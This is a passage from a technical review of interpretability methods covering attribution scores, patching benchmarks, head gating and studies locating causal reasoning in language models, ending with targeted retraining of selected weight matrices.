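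Other studies of selected units were more successful. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), ablating the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon lowered performance on grammaticality judgements by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. How consistently a phenomenon activated the same units across sentences did not predict the size of its ablation effect, so a stable ranking isn't necessarily accurate. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) ablated theory-of-mind units in 20 models, with the least active units as a control, and concluded that the selected units were generally involved in pragmatic tasks, which require understanding what a speaker implies. The study used several sets of contrasting texts, and Jamaa and colleagues themselves recommend a wider range of stimuli.

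### How well the scores recover circuits

A shortlist is a set, so it makes sense to test the whole set. The benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, MIB, does this for circuits. It keeps the highest-ranked connections between components and replaces everything else with activations from the counterfactual prompt. If m is the logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

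where m_empty comes from a run with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference. The benchmark measures f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and averages the distance between f and 1. On this measure 0 is best, and random rankings get about 0.7:

| Ranking method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Mary and John, Llama-3.1 8B | Easy science, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science, Llama-3.1 8B |
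|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Path-averaged gradients, connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The path-averaged method, which takes gradients at five points between the counterfactual and original inputs, was the best on average across the benchmark. Plain attribution patching was often close behind and slightly better on the hard science questions. Both were far better than random on every task in the table.

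Exact patching did badly on Qwen, even though it measures each connection's effect without approximation. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of changing single connections may not predict what happens when many change together. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and tested how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the rest. Attribution patching scored 0.73 and exact patching 0.28, where chance is 0.5. A score that takes less compute can therefore disagree with single interventions and still identify the circuit better.

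The last row of the table is the most relevant to weight matrices. Rankings of whole heads and MLP blocks did much worse than rankings of connections, and on science questions they were barely better than random. Part of this gap arises because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, which makes circuits of whole components large. But a matrix is also a coarse unit, so the excellent results for connections may not carry over to it.

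*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams that tried to improve on these results. There was little room for improvement on the distance measure. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, the best entries got 0.02, compared with 0.03 for path-averaged gradients. The gains were larger on the area under the curve of f, which is higher when a method finds components that help the model answer correctly. A combination of four scoring methods reached 2.43 on this measure, compared with 1.85 for path-averaged gradients.

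Another team resampled the data, discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples, and also changed how it assembled the circuit. Its results were among the best on most of the tasks it entered. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B, however, its distance from the full model was 0.45, much worse than the 0.14 for path-averaged gradients. Filtering out unstable scores takes little compute and seems worth trying for matrices too, but the final set still needs testing.

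### Effects that do not add up

For two components A and B, the interaction is

interaction = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) found clear interactions between attention heads in GPT-2 small. They then compared ways of choosing a set of heads to patch. One method takes the heads with the largest individual effects, measured exactly. Another, a greedy search, adds one head at a time and remeasures all the remaining heads after each addition. Their own method gives each head a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to find a good set.

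One study measured how much patching a set of attention heads changed a model's gender bias. In GPT-2 medium on the WinoGender test, ranking heads by their individual effects and patching the top 10% gave an effect of 0.191, compared with 0.208 for the same number of heads chosen by greedy search and 0.203 by gradient descent. Ranking therefore achieved 92% of the greedy result, in under three minutes instead of six hours. In Llama-3.2-1B on the WinoBias test, again with 10% of the heads, ranking achieved only 0.279, less than both gradient descent (0.752) and the best of 1,000 random sets (0.322).

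These rankings used the exact effect of each head on its own, so better estimates of the individual effects would not have helped. But the comparison favours methods that search for the set of heads with the largest joint effect. The measure of bias is a ratio with no upper limit, and the heads that can together change it most may not be the ones that normally produce the bias.

### Scores learned from interventions

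If components interact, one solution is to learn the scores while changing many components at once. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each component an adjustable score sᵢ, initially zero, and repeat four steps:

1. Choose a random number k of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and c makes the weights add up to k.
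3. Run the model with each component's output mixed from αᵢ parts of its own value and 1 − αᵢ parts of its value on the counterfactual prompt.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model keeps its original answer.

Because k ranges from almost none of the components to almost all of them, the scores come to reflect many combinations of components. The first adjustment to the scores is essentially attribution patching computed on the mixed run, and later adjustments can correct its errors.

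The method leads the MIB leaderboard with an average of 5.6 for the area under the curve, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The ratio of these averages doesn't measure relative accuracy, because faithfulness can rise far above 1 and inflate the average when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure of how often small circuits give the original answer. On that measure, their standard method was either the best or close behind path-averaged gradients, depending on the type of component, so gradients remain competitive for finding a small set.

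They also found that the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as the learned scores did, but ranked MLP blocks differently. Exact patching supported the learned scores, so the gradient methods were wrong about the MLP blocks. Each layer has seven matrices, and the gradient ranks of the three in the MLP block most need checking.

The same procedure can score weights directly. Instead of mixing activations from two prompts, it mixes weights from two versions of a model:

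W = W_base + α (W_tuned − W_base)

This is a gradual form of weight patching, applied here to many single rows and columns of the matrices at once. In a case study of how instruction-tuned models refuse harmful requests, the learned scores identified 1–2% of the weights as responsible for refusal and largely separated them from the weights needed for other skills. A gradient-based ranking did this less well.

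In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) scale each attention head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. They fit the gates twice to make the correct text as probable as possible, once with slight pressure to open every gate and once with slight pressure to close every gate. They classify a head as helpful if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, interfering if its gate closes despite the pressure to open, and irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure both times.

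In four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, ablations on mathematics, grammar and common-sense questions had the effects the scores predicted. Removing helpful heads lowered the probability of the correct text, removing interfering heads raised it, and removing irrelevant heads changed it little. This is a fairly weak test because Nam and colleagues had fitted the gates to that same probability. A stronger test used heads that patching experiments had linked to word tasks and abstract patterns. These heads had significantly higher scores for helping than the other heads, although each head's score was the highest from 10 or 20 separate fits.

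The scores also varied between fits. On grammar questions, only 0.7–1.5% of heads counted as helpful in all ten fits, but 68–73% did in at least one. On mathematics, 18–38% counted as helpful in all ten. Apparently, several different sets of heads are enough for the grammar questions and each fit finds one of them, so a list from a single fit would not show that the other sets exist.

A contrastive version comes closest to the purpose of the contrast score. It looks for gates that preserve one kind of prompt and disable another, by minimising

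loss(prompts to keep) − loss(prompts to disable)

plus the pressure on the gates. Nam and colleagues used six word tasks, such as forming plurals, and presented each either through ten examples or through an instruction with a single example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth. With gates that kept the ten-example format, accuracy on plurals fell from 98% to 92% with ten examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. With gates that kept instructions, it fell to 0% with ten examples, but also to 21% with instructions. Performance in the preserved format held up on four of the six tasks when that format was examples, and on three when it was instructions.

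For causal reasoning, one could fit gates on weight matrices instead of attention heads, so that the model fails on the causal stories but still solves the equally difficult non-causal chains. Testing the gates on new templates would show directly whether the two abilities can be separated.

### Visible patterns without an effect

Hidden states can show a clear pattern that the model doesn't need. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied models that carry out intermediate steps in hidden states instead of written text. They trained versions of GPT-2 small with two published methods, Coconut and CODI, to follow links through a graph or solve arithmetic problems.

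Earlier work had interpreted Coconut's hidden steps as a search that starts with several candidate nodes and then narrows in on the right one. Aswal and colleagues found that pattern again, but also found it in a control model in which fixed learned tokens replaced the hidden states that Coconut feeds back into itself. They then removed the hidden steps when testing the models:

| Model | Graph, steps kept | Graph, steps removed | Arithmetic, steps kept | Arithmetic, steps removed |
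|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed learned tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut lost most of its accuracy on arithmetic without the steps, but on the graph task, where the search pattern appeared, these models didn't need them at all. A gap between the hidden states for counterfactual and paraphrased prompts could likewise appear in computation that the model doesn't need.

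Gradients predicted the effects of interventions better. For each hidden step, Aswal and colleagues found the few directions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the loss gradients. Removing these directions lowered arithmetic accuracy in every model, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. On the graph task, removing them did not lower accuracy, but in Coconut and the fixed-token model, greatly magnifying them changed more answers than magnifying random directions did. The gradients therefore identified directions that could influence the answer, even when removing those directions did not reduce accuracy.

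### When to use a score as a first filter

Scores predict intervention results best when the components are small, the score includes the change between two prompts, and the researcher needs only the top of the list. Under these conditions, gradients are a reasonable way to narrow thousands of heads or connections to a few hundred candidates. The ranking within that group is not very reliable, and a low score is weak grounds for excluding an MLP block, a late component or a possible backup component. Comparing hidden states or activations is an even weaker filter, because it includes no information about the effect on the answer.

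Whole matrices are few enough to test exactly, so the contrast score shouldn't decide which ones to test, though it can help to interpret the results. Spot checks of the excluded matrices are surprisingly uninformative. Suppose a researcher shortlists ten of 224 matrices and ablates 30 of the other 214 at random. If 18 of those 214 matter, the sample will miss all 18 about 6% of the time.

Testing every matrix also shows how well contrast scores correlate with exact effects for the model and questions being studied, which results from another model cannot establish. If the correlation is high, the researcher has some grounds for using the score on single heads or rows, where exact tests take more compute. If it is low, the next step is to ablate increasingly large groups of the highest-scoring matrices and compare the effects with those of ablating matched random groups. A drop in performance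 that appears only when many high-scoring matrices are removed together would suggest redundancy, as in Ye's sorting models. If removing the high-scoring groups does no more damage than removing the random ones, the score is not a useful filter.

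## What has been found about causal reasoning inside language models

Researchers have traced the processing of causal language and causal questions to layers, attention heads and connections between components. None of the main studies ranks whole weight matrices, and few include a control for wording. Their results still suggest where to search for these matrices and which controls to use.

### Causal words in short sentences

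In an early study, *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths*, Lee, Lum and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on sentences such as "Alice went to the craft fair because she wants to buy handmade gifts". They measured the share of each head's attention that ran between the cause and the effect. The heads with the largest shares were concentrated in the first two or three layers, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the model handles causal syntax there.

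They then replaced one word so that the cause no longer made sense, and patched the output of each attention head between the two versions. In most templates the same three heads had large effects, one each in layers 8, 10 and 11 (counting from 0, so 11 is the last).

The attention shares are weak evidence because they show which words a head attends to, but not whether the answer depends on that attention. Patching does intervene on the model, but a nonsensical sentence also contains words that rarely occur together. Replacing "bored" with "sleepy" in "we went shopping because we were bored" could affect a head that responds only to how well "shopping" and "sleepy" fit together. Making the same swap in a sentence with "and" instead of "because" would help to distinguish a response to causal meaning from a response to word fit.

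Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, studied two larger models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which have 32 layers each. The models had to choose "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning." Replacing "yet" with "so" changes the answer from "unable" to "able". Patching attention outputs affected the answer in early to middle layers when done at the word "so" or "yet", and in later middle layers when done at the last token. Patching the whole layer's output at the last token had little effect in the lower layers and flipped the answer at around layer 15. Patching the outputs of MLP blocks made little difference.

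Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that the early and middle layers encode the relation and that later layers mostly pass on a decision. But the result at "so" and "yet" has a simpler explanation. These are different words, so their vectors differ before the first layer, and replacing the hidden state at that position in an early layer amounts to replacing the word. The patch stops working once the relevant information has been copied to later tokens. It therefore shows when this copying happens, but not that the early and middle layers work out a causal relation.

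Their sentences would allow a better test, in which changing both the connective and the negation alters the relation but keeps the answer the same. After "She breaks rules", "so" goes with "unable" and "yet" with "able", and adding "not" reverses this. Each of their patching pairs changed only one of the two, which flips the answer. Keeping the answer the same matters because some layers favoured one answer regardless of which was correct. In Llama, the attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push towards "unable", and those of layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly pushed towards "able".

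The format of the prompt also affected which connections had the highest attribution scores. Bhattacharyya and Wein listed the top 1,000 connections for each kind of prompt. Lists for prompts with and without worked examples shared 51% of their connections, or 33.9% for sentences with negative verbs. Lists for positive and negative verbs shared more of their connections, 60.8% without examples and 79.4% with two.

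In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) searched for the connections behind 13 relations between sentences, including those marked by "because" and "so". Each prompt offered two continuations, such as Bob going to the canteen or the canteen being closed. The first is right after "Bob is hungry, so" and the second after "Bob is hungry, but". They first trained GPT-2 medium on the task, to about 80% accuracy. On average across the relations, about 200 connections, or 0.2% of the total, recovered around 90% of the model's logit difference. For "because" and "so", a merged set of connections worked at least as well as the separate sets, which suggests that the model uses many of the same connections whether the cause or the effect comes first.

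### Information that a model holds but does not use

A model can encode a fact about a causal story without using it to answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* provides the clearest example, using 80 yes/no questions from CLadder whose stories contradict common knowledge, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered only 35.0–52.5% of them correctly. A probe, which is a simple classifier, was trained on the models' hidden states for stories that agree with common knowledge. On the contradictory stories, it still recovered the correct answer from the last token at least 96.9% of the time in every model.

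Several controls support the probe result. A probe trained on shuffled labels was 30 to 36 percentage points less accurate. Accuracy was still above 91.9% at two layers fixed in advance, so choosing the best layer can't explain the result. Applying the model's own output matrix to the hidden state at the probed layer gave only 50.0–58.3% accuracy, so the information was not yet in the form of an answer.

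A small example shows how encoded and used information can come apart. Suppose that a hidden state has two entries. The first, s, is 1 if the story states that smoking causes cancer and −1 if it states that smoking prevents it. The second, k, is 1 because common knowledge favours "Yes". If the later layers compute

F = 0.1s + 2k

then F is 2.1 for the first story and 1.9 for the second, so the model answers "Yes" to both. A probe can read s perfectly. Setting s to zero makes both scores 2.0, which removes the entire difference between the two prompts but changes neither answer.

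The interventions in *Causal Tongue-Tie* gave similar results. In a late hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction that distinguished paired questions eliminated 96.3% of the difference between their next-token probabilities. Removing a direction found in the same way from nonsense stories eliminated 31.7%, and removing a random direction eliminated almost none. Yet shifting the hidden state along the first direction by two standard deviations changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The direction affects the model's probabilities but doesn't control its answers. The removal test used 30 pairs of ordinary commonsense questions rather than the questions that the models got wrong.

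Replacing the whole hidden state was more effective. For 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered incorrectly, copying in the state from a matched commonsense question corrected 57.1%, well above the controls. But the state was copied at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the last token's hidden state is close to being the answer. It may have carried over the other question's answer without repairing any causal reasoning.

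This gap should be interpreted with caution. *Causal Tongue-Tie* acknowledges that its original labels partly depended on how the question was phrased, so it adds six stricter groups of stories that separate a direct cause from a common cause or a mere correlation. In Qwen2.5-14B, both the probe and the model's yes/no answers were correct on every group. The best-controlled test therefore shows that the model encodes the distinction, but shows no gap between what it encodes and what it answers. When the two most closely matched groups were excluded from the probe's training data, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%. The model still answered every question correctly, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

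The answer format had a large effect. On the stories that contradict common knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% when asked whether one thing caused the other, and 98.8% when asked to choose between the two causal directions, labelled A and B. The gradient comparison could therefore miss a matrix if it uses only logit("Yes") − logit("No") and the matrix's information reaches the answer only in another format. Repeating the ranking with logit("A") − logit("B"), with the labels swapped in half of the prompts, would help check for this.

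*COMPASS* (2026) similarly finds that several attention heads carry information about whether the model's attempt at a problem is correct, but that intervening on them changes the answer in only a few cases. Using a probe to find the heads that affect the answer would therefore select far too many.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a study of everyday causal reasoning, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) used small word substitutions to separate neurons that responded more to the particular things in a story from neurons that responded more to its causal structure. They then disturbed the neurons and found that the first kind contributed more to the model's resemblance to people. Both people and models made errors such as expecting soup on a table to get warmer when somebody turns on the stove.

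This result concerns resemblance to people, not correctness. The 142 participants averaged 71%, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% but matched the human pattern less closely. The neurons that respond to structure could still matter more for answering correctly, so a study that ranks components by their effect on accuracy might select different ones.

### Renaming the variables

Yu and Zhou found that models lose accuracy on causal questions when symbols replace the variable names. The renaming may remove information the model needs, or the model may still have the information but fail to use it. *Vernier* tests these explanations by training models on both versions of the questions and examining what changes inside them.

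The training leaves the original weights fixed and adds small adjustments to the query, key, value and output matrices of every attention layer. It rewards correct answers to both versions and penalises disagreement between them. The 1,500 training questions come from CLadder. The two other tests in the table are CRASS, which asks about counterfactual situations, and e-CARE. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B:

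| Test | Original names, before → after | Symbols, before → after | Gap in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 62.5% → 86.8% | 54.5% → 89.3% | 8.0 → −2.5 |
| CRASS | 84.5% → 87.0% | 50.5% → 62.2% | 34.0 → 24.8 |
| e-CARE | 81.5% → 81.0% | 58.5% → 62.2% | 23.0 → 18.8 |

The paired prompts account for most of the improvement. Training on the original questions alone left a gap of 9.5 points on CLadder, while training on both versions without the penalty for disagreement reduced it to 1.0.

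The CLadder scores are less informative than they look. In larger samples, the gaps before training were not clearly different from zero. Training on answers alone also raised accuracy far more on CLadder than on CausalFlip, where similar questions have opposite answers. Clarke and colleagues found that a simple classifier could exploit regularities in CLadder, so the models may have learned some of those too. The smaller improvement on CRASS is better evidence of transfer.

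Training also made the model's internal representations of the two versions more similar. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between their final tokens rose from 0.963 to 0.995. When the representations were averaged over all tokens, the similarity rose by only 0.006, another example of how pooling can hide a change.

Hidden states could also become more similar because the model had discarded information. To test for this, *Vernier* includes a probe that identifies which of 12 groups of variable names an original question used. The probe's accuracy on the renamed questions rose from 48.0% to 69.5% after training. This is evidence that the model did not lose information about the story, but not that it kept the causal structure specifically. A renamed question can still contain phrases such as "ringing X₃" and "silent X₃", which make an alarm easy to guess. The topic also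 does not affect the correct answer, because CLadder supplies the probabilities.

*Vernier* tests the hidden states directly by copying the final token's state from the original question into the model's run on the renamed question, using models without the extra training. Copying the state 80% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy on the renamed questions from 53.5% to 60.5%, close to the 61.5% for the originals. With the copied state, the model's answer matched its answer to the original question 97% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 99.5% in Qwen2.5-14B and at least 98% in Llama-3.1-8B.

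As a control, copying the state from a random question into Qwen2.5-7B gave 68.5% agreement. Agreement could be this high even if the patch always copied the donor's answer. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time, two unrelated questions will get the same answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Patches from questions with a different answer also pushed the model towards the donor's answer. These results show that the final token holds the answer by this depth, but not where the model worked it out.

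A fixed correction to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B did not work. The best of the linear maps and small networks tried still left a gap of 5.0 points on CLadder and 31.0 on CRASS. This suggests that the difference between original and renamed prompts varies with the question, so averaging it over many stories could cancel much of it.

The training adjusted four matrices in every attention layer, so it doesn't identify any particular one. It also failed in some models. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini showed little sign of the internal changes, and Mistral-7B lost other abilities at the standard training speed.

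### Following the steps or taking a shortcut

The patching in *Vernier* shows that an answer is present but not how the model reached it. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied how a model reaches its answer. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on chains of addition and subtraction, and it had to answer without writing down any steps.

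When every problem listed its steps in the order of calculation, the model solved all the test problems with up to five steps. It solved 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven, although it had never seen chains that long. To check whether it calculated intermediate results, Lin and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two steps, sometimes so that the second step's result changed and sometimes so that it stayed the same. Patching at later steps had a much smaller effect when the result stayed the same, so the model was passing on the result rather than all the original numbers.

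This design is useful for causal stories because a researcher could change how a tank gets filled while still leaving it full. A matrix that carries the state of the tank should respond much less to this change than to a change that leaves the tank empty.

A model trained on steps in varying order behaved differently, solving 92% of five-step problems in which no variable was subtracted from something else, 20% of those with one such subtraction and 4% of those with two. Lin and colleagues explain this as a shortcut in which the model chains the numbers together. If a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, the chain 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the correct value of c, 9. If b is 3 − a instead, the same chain gives 9, but the correct value is −1.

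Larger models from 2024 showed a similar pattern when they had to answer directly. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two steps subtracted a variable. The study did not examine the larger models' internal states, so their errors are the only evidence that they use a shortcut.

The valve story needs a similar variation in which only an empty tank trips the alarm. The answer then becomes "No", and a model that relies only on the opened valve gets it wrong. A model could still get the right answer by counting the reversals, so the test set should mix several structures.

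### Causal reasoning or answering in general

*Vernier* includes the most direct comparison between causal and non-causal tasks. Replacing object names with symbols also lowered accuracy on two non-causal tasks, logical deduction and questions about coloured objects. Training on both versions reduced these gaps, and patching the final token had a similar effect. On logical deduction, the patch raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on renamed questions from 63% to 77%. On coloured objects, it raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 25% to 75%, but that test had only 20 questions.

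The similar results suggest that the patch acts on something these tasks share, such as the answer at the final token. The one difference was that a small network could partly correct the hidden states on the non-causal tasks but not on the causal ones. The reason is unknown, and two small tasks aren't enough to tell whether causality is responsible.

Miao and Kan also found evidence that GPT-2 uses some of the same connections for different tasks. They tested the connections it uses to complete names in sentences about Mary and John in place of those found for relations such as "because" and "so". These recovered about 50% of the full model's logit difference. Before patching, the logit difference is well below zero because the model gives the other continuation a higher logit, so reaching 50% means that the name-completion connections reversed this preference on average. Both tasks may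 depend on copying something from earlier in the prompt, but the connections found for the relations themselves did better, so copying is probably not the whole explanation.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested whether attention heads found with symbols also affect decisions in ordinary language. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, some B and the rest C, and had no correct answer. They looked for heads that accounted for how the balance of Bs and Cs shifted the model's preference between two words. They then gave Pythia-410M a set of 16 short reports on whether something was, for example, open or closed, and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. The task involves weighing evidence rather than causal reasoning, but it tests whether artificial prompts can stand in for natural ones.

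The model answered 77.2% of these questions correctly. Removing eight heads chosen with the symbolic prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 15.2 for eight heads chosen with natural language and 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads chosen with symbolic prompts therefore matter for natural language too, but removing them has only about half the effect. A ranking based on stories with made-up words or symbols also needs to be tested on ordinary stories.

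Li and colleagues acknowledge that the shared heads might process evidence or might only help the model write "yes" and "no". The second explanation is quite likely, because their method first ranks heads by how directly they push the model towards one of the two answer words. One set of heads, chosen with "various" and "successful" as the answers, accounted for 77.2% of the shift between "yes" and "no" but only 38.2% of the shift between "cat" and "dog". Heads chosen for "cat" and "dog" accounted for 64.2% of the latter shift. A head's effect therefore depends partly on which words the model has to answer with.

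### Where the studies agree and conflict

The studies differ in what they changed and in what they used for comparison:

| Study | Models with interventions | What the intervention located | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Three heads in later layers | Nonsensical sentences |
| Bhattacharyya and Wein | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Attention layers | "Yet" in place of "so" |
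| Miao and Kan | GPT-2 medium | About 200 connections | Connections for completing names |
| *Causal Tongue-Tie* | Qwen2.5-7B | A direction in a late hidden state | Directions from nonsense stories and at random |
| *Vernier* | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Llama-3.1-8B | The final token's hidden state | Two non-causal tasks |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-2, trained from scratch | Attention and MLP blocks by layer | Steps in fixed or varying order |

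The studies broadly agree that attention carries information to the final token, which holds the answer well before the last layer. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) adds some support from small transformers trained to make numerical predictions about counterfactual cases. Models with only attention layers could learn the task, and depth mattered even when the total number of heads was fixed at eight. The task relies on copying values from earlier in the prompt, so attention could be expected to do much of the computation.

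The depth at which the answer appears differs between tasks. For "able" and "unable" it appeared around layer 15 of 32, while in *Vernier* the patches worked best at 80% of a model's depth. CLadder questions are longer and contain several probabilities, so the model may need more layers to reach an answer. A search that keeps only the layers found with short sentences could exclude layers that matter for harder questions.

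The evidence about MLP blocks conflicts more clearly. Bhattacharyya and Wein found that patching the blocks' outputs had little effect, but Lin and colleagues found large effects in the first and last layers. The connective task mainly requires the model to carry over the meaning of one word, whereas arithmetic also requires calculation. Causal questions can require either, so the search should still include the MLP matrices.

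The findings about encoded information and shortcuts are easier to reconcile, because a model may encode a relation that the prompt states outright, such as smoking preventing cancer, and still take a shortcut when it has to combine several relations. *Causal Tongue-Tie* mostly tests whether models encode stated relations, while Lin and colleagues mostly test whether models can combine them. The matrices that respond when the prompt reverses a single cause and effect may therefore differ from those needed to follow a causal chain.

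Small models and short prompts limit all these conclusions. Three of the six studies in the table intervened only on versions of GPT-2, and none intervened on a model with more than 14 billion parameters. The probes in *Causal Tongue-Tie* covered models of up to 72 billion parameters, but probes can't show which information a model uses. Bhattacharyya and Wein's hand-checked test set had only 30 sentences. In such short sentences, one connective or one unusual word can determine the answer, so the model may not need to work out the causal relation.

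The experiments also mostly required an immediate answer, without written reasoning. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) shows that this can matter a lot in models that process both images and text. Setting the outputs of three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B to zero reduced the accuracy of its direct answers about relations to chance, but accuracy returned to 100% when the model reasoned in writing with those heads still zeroed. The model therefore did not need the heads for these questions when it could write out its reasoning. Matrices found with immediate answers to causal questions could also be unnecessary when a model writes out its steps.

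## Retraining or editing the matrices that were found

If ten of a model's 224 matrices carry most of its causal reasoning, a developer might improve that reasoning by changing only those ten. The developer could retrain them on causal questions with every other weight frozen, or edit them directly by setting new values from a formula or a measurement. Either way, the developer hopes that a narrower change will do less harm to the model's other abilities.

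Retraining often uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For an m × n matrix, LoRA with rank r trains r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

If retraining the shortlisted matrices improves the model's answers, then changing those matrices is enough to produce the improvement. The improvement doesn't show that the ability was there before retraining, because training can build a new computation in weights that used to do something else. It also doesn't show that retraining other matrices would have worked less well.

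### What a fair comparison needs

The last point calls for several versions of the same training run:

| Weights trained | What the comparison with the shortlist tests |
|---|---|
| Random matrices of the same types | Whether the ranking beats chance |
| Matrices chosen by depth alone | Whether the ranking adds anything to knowing the right layers |
| Matrices with the largest weights or activations | Whether a simpler rule works as well |
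| All matrices | Whether restricting the training helps at all |

As with ablation, the smaller sets should match the shortlist in number of parameters, and the tests should include non-causal chains and ordinary text as well as new causal stories. The learning rate should also be tuned separately for each version, since a given rate changes the output more when more weights are trained. The researcher should repeat each run to see how much the results vary.

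*MechSparse* (2026) shows why the table should include simple selection rules. It used evidence about a model's mechanisms to choose which weights of an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model to train. On information extraction, this method clearly beat choosing random weights or weights with large gradients, but it only tied with choosing the largest weights and did slightly worse than choosing by activation size. Comparing it only with random weights would have made it look better than it was.

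None of the studies below used causal questions to find matrices and then retrained those matrices. *Vernier* trained on causal questions, but it adjusted attention matrices in every layer.

### Training only the selected components

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, report one of the more favourable results. Their method improves a model's solutions to school mathematics problems in three steps:

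1. Find the word where a solution goes wrong. The model writes one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. The researchers then give it longer and longer openings of the incorrect one, until the model can no longer finish with the right answer.
2. Find the components that favour the right word at that point. The method learns a gate for each MLP neuron and for each head's query, key and value weights. An open gate doubles the component's output. Training adjusts the gates to raise the logit of the right word above that of the wrong one, with a penalty for each open gate.
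3. Train only the components with open gates, for up to 50 steps, to widen the same difference in logits.

The table shows the gains in percentage points on GSM-Symbolic, a test that generates many versions of each problem. The fourth column leaves out the second step and trains every component:

| Model | Components selected | Gain, selected components | Gain, all components | Gain, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
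| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

Training a very small part of the model is therefore enough to get most of the improvement. But training the whole model worked about as well, so the selection didn't raise accuracy. It didn't clearly protect other abilities either, since scores on four tests of general knowledge and truthfulness rose or fell by at most two points with or without it.

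The main results also lack a comparison with the same number of random components, so they can't show that these particular components mattered. The choice of word seems to have mattered more. When Prakash and colleagues used the first word where the two solutions differed, the gain from the selected components in Gemma-2-2B fell from 11.4 points to 2.9. The LoRA column is a looser comparison because those models were trained on different data. All the test problems came from the same 100 templates as the training problems, so the gains may not extend to new kinds of problem.

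Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, trained every component but at different speeds. They first estimated each component's causal effect on arithmetic answers, using gradients averaged along a path between two inputs. The learning rate for component g was then

rate_g = rate₀ · (s_g − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

where s_g is the component's effect and rate₀ is the usual learning rate. If the effects range from −0.2 to 0.8, a component with no effect learns at a fifth of the usual rate, and the most harmful one doesn't learn at all.

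The training problems had two or three operations, the test problems had four to seven, and all values were single digits. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Training | Usual learning rate | Four operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 15% |
| Same rate everywhere | 0.00001 | 73% | 25% |
| Same rate everywhere | 0.00005 | 77% | 22% |
| Same rate everywhere | 0.0001 | 12% | 11% |
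| Rate scaled by effect | 0.00001 | 82% | 26% |
| Rate scaled by effect | 0.00005 | 86% | 33% |
| Rate scaled by effect | 0.0001 | 69% | 24% |

Scaling helped at every rate and in four other small models. An earlier method that trains only selected components came in between, with 82% on four operations and 24% on seven. This is better evidence for using causal scores than the mathematics study provides, because the comparison with ordinary training consistently favours them.

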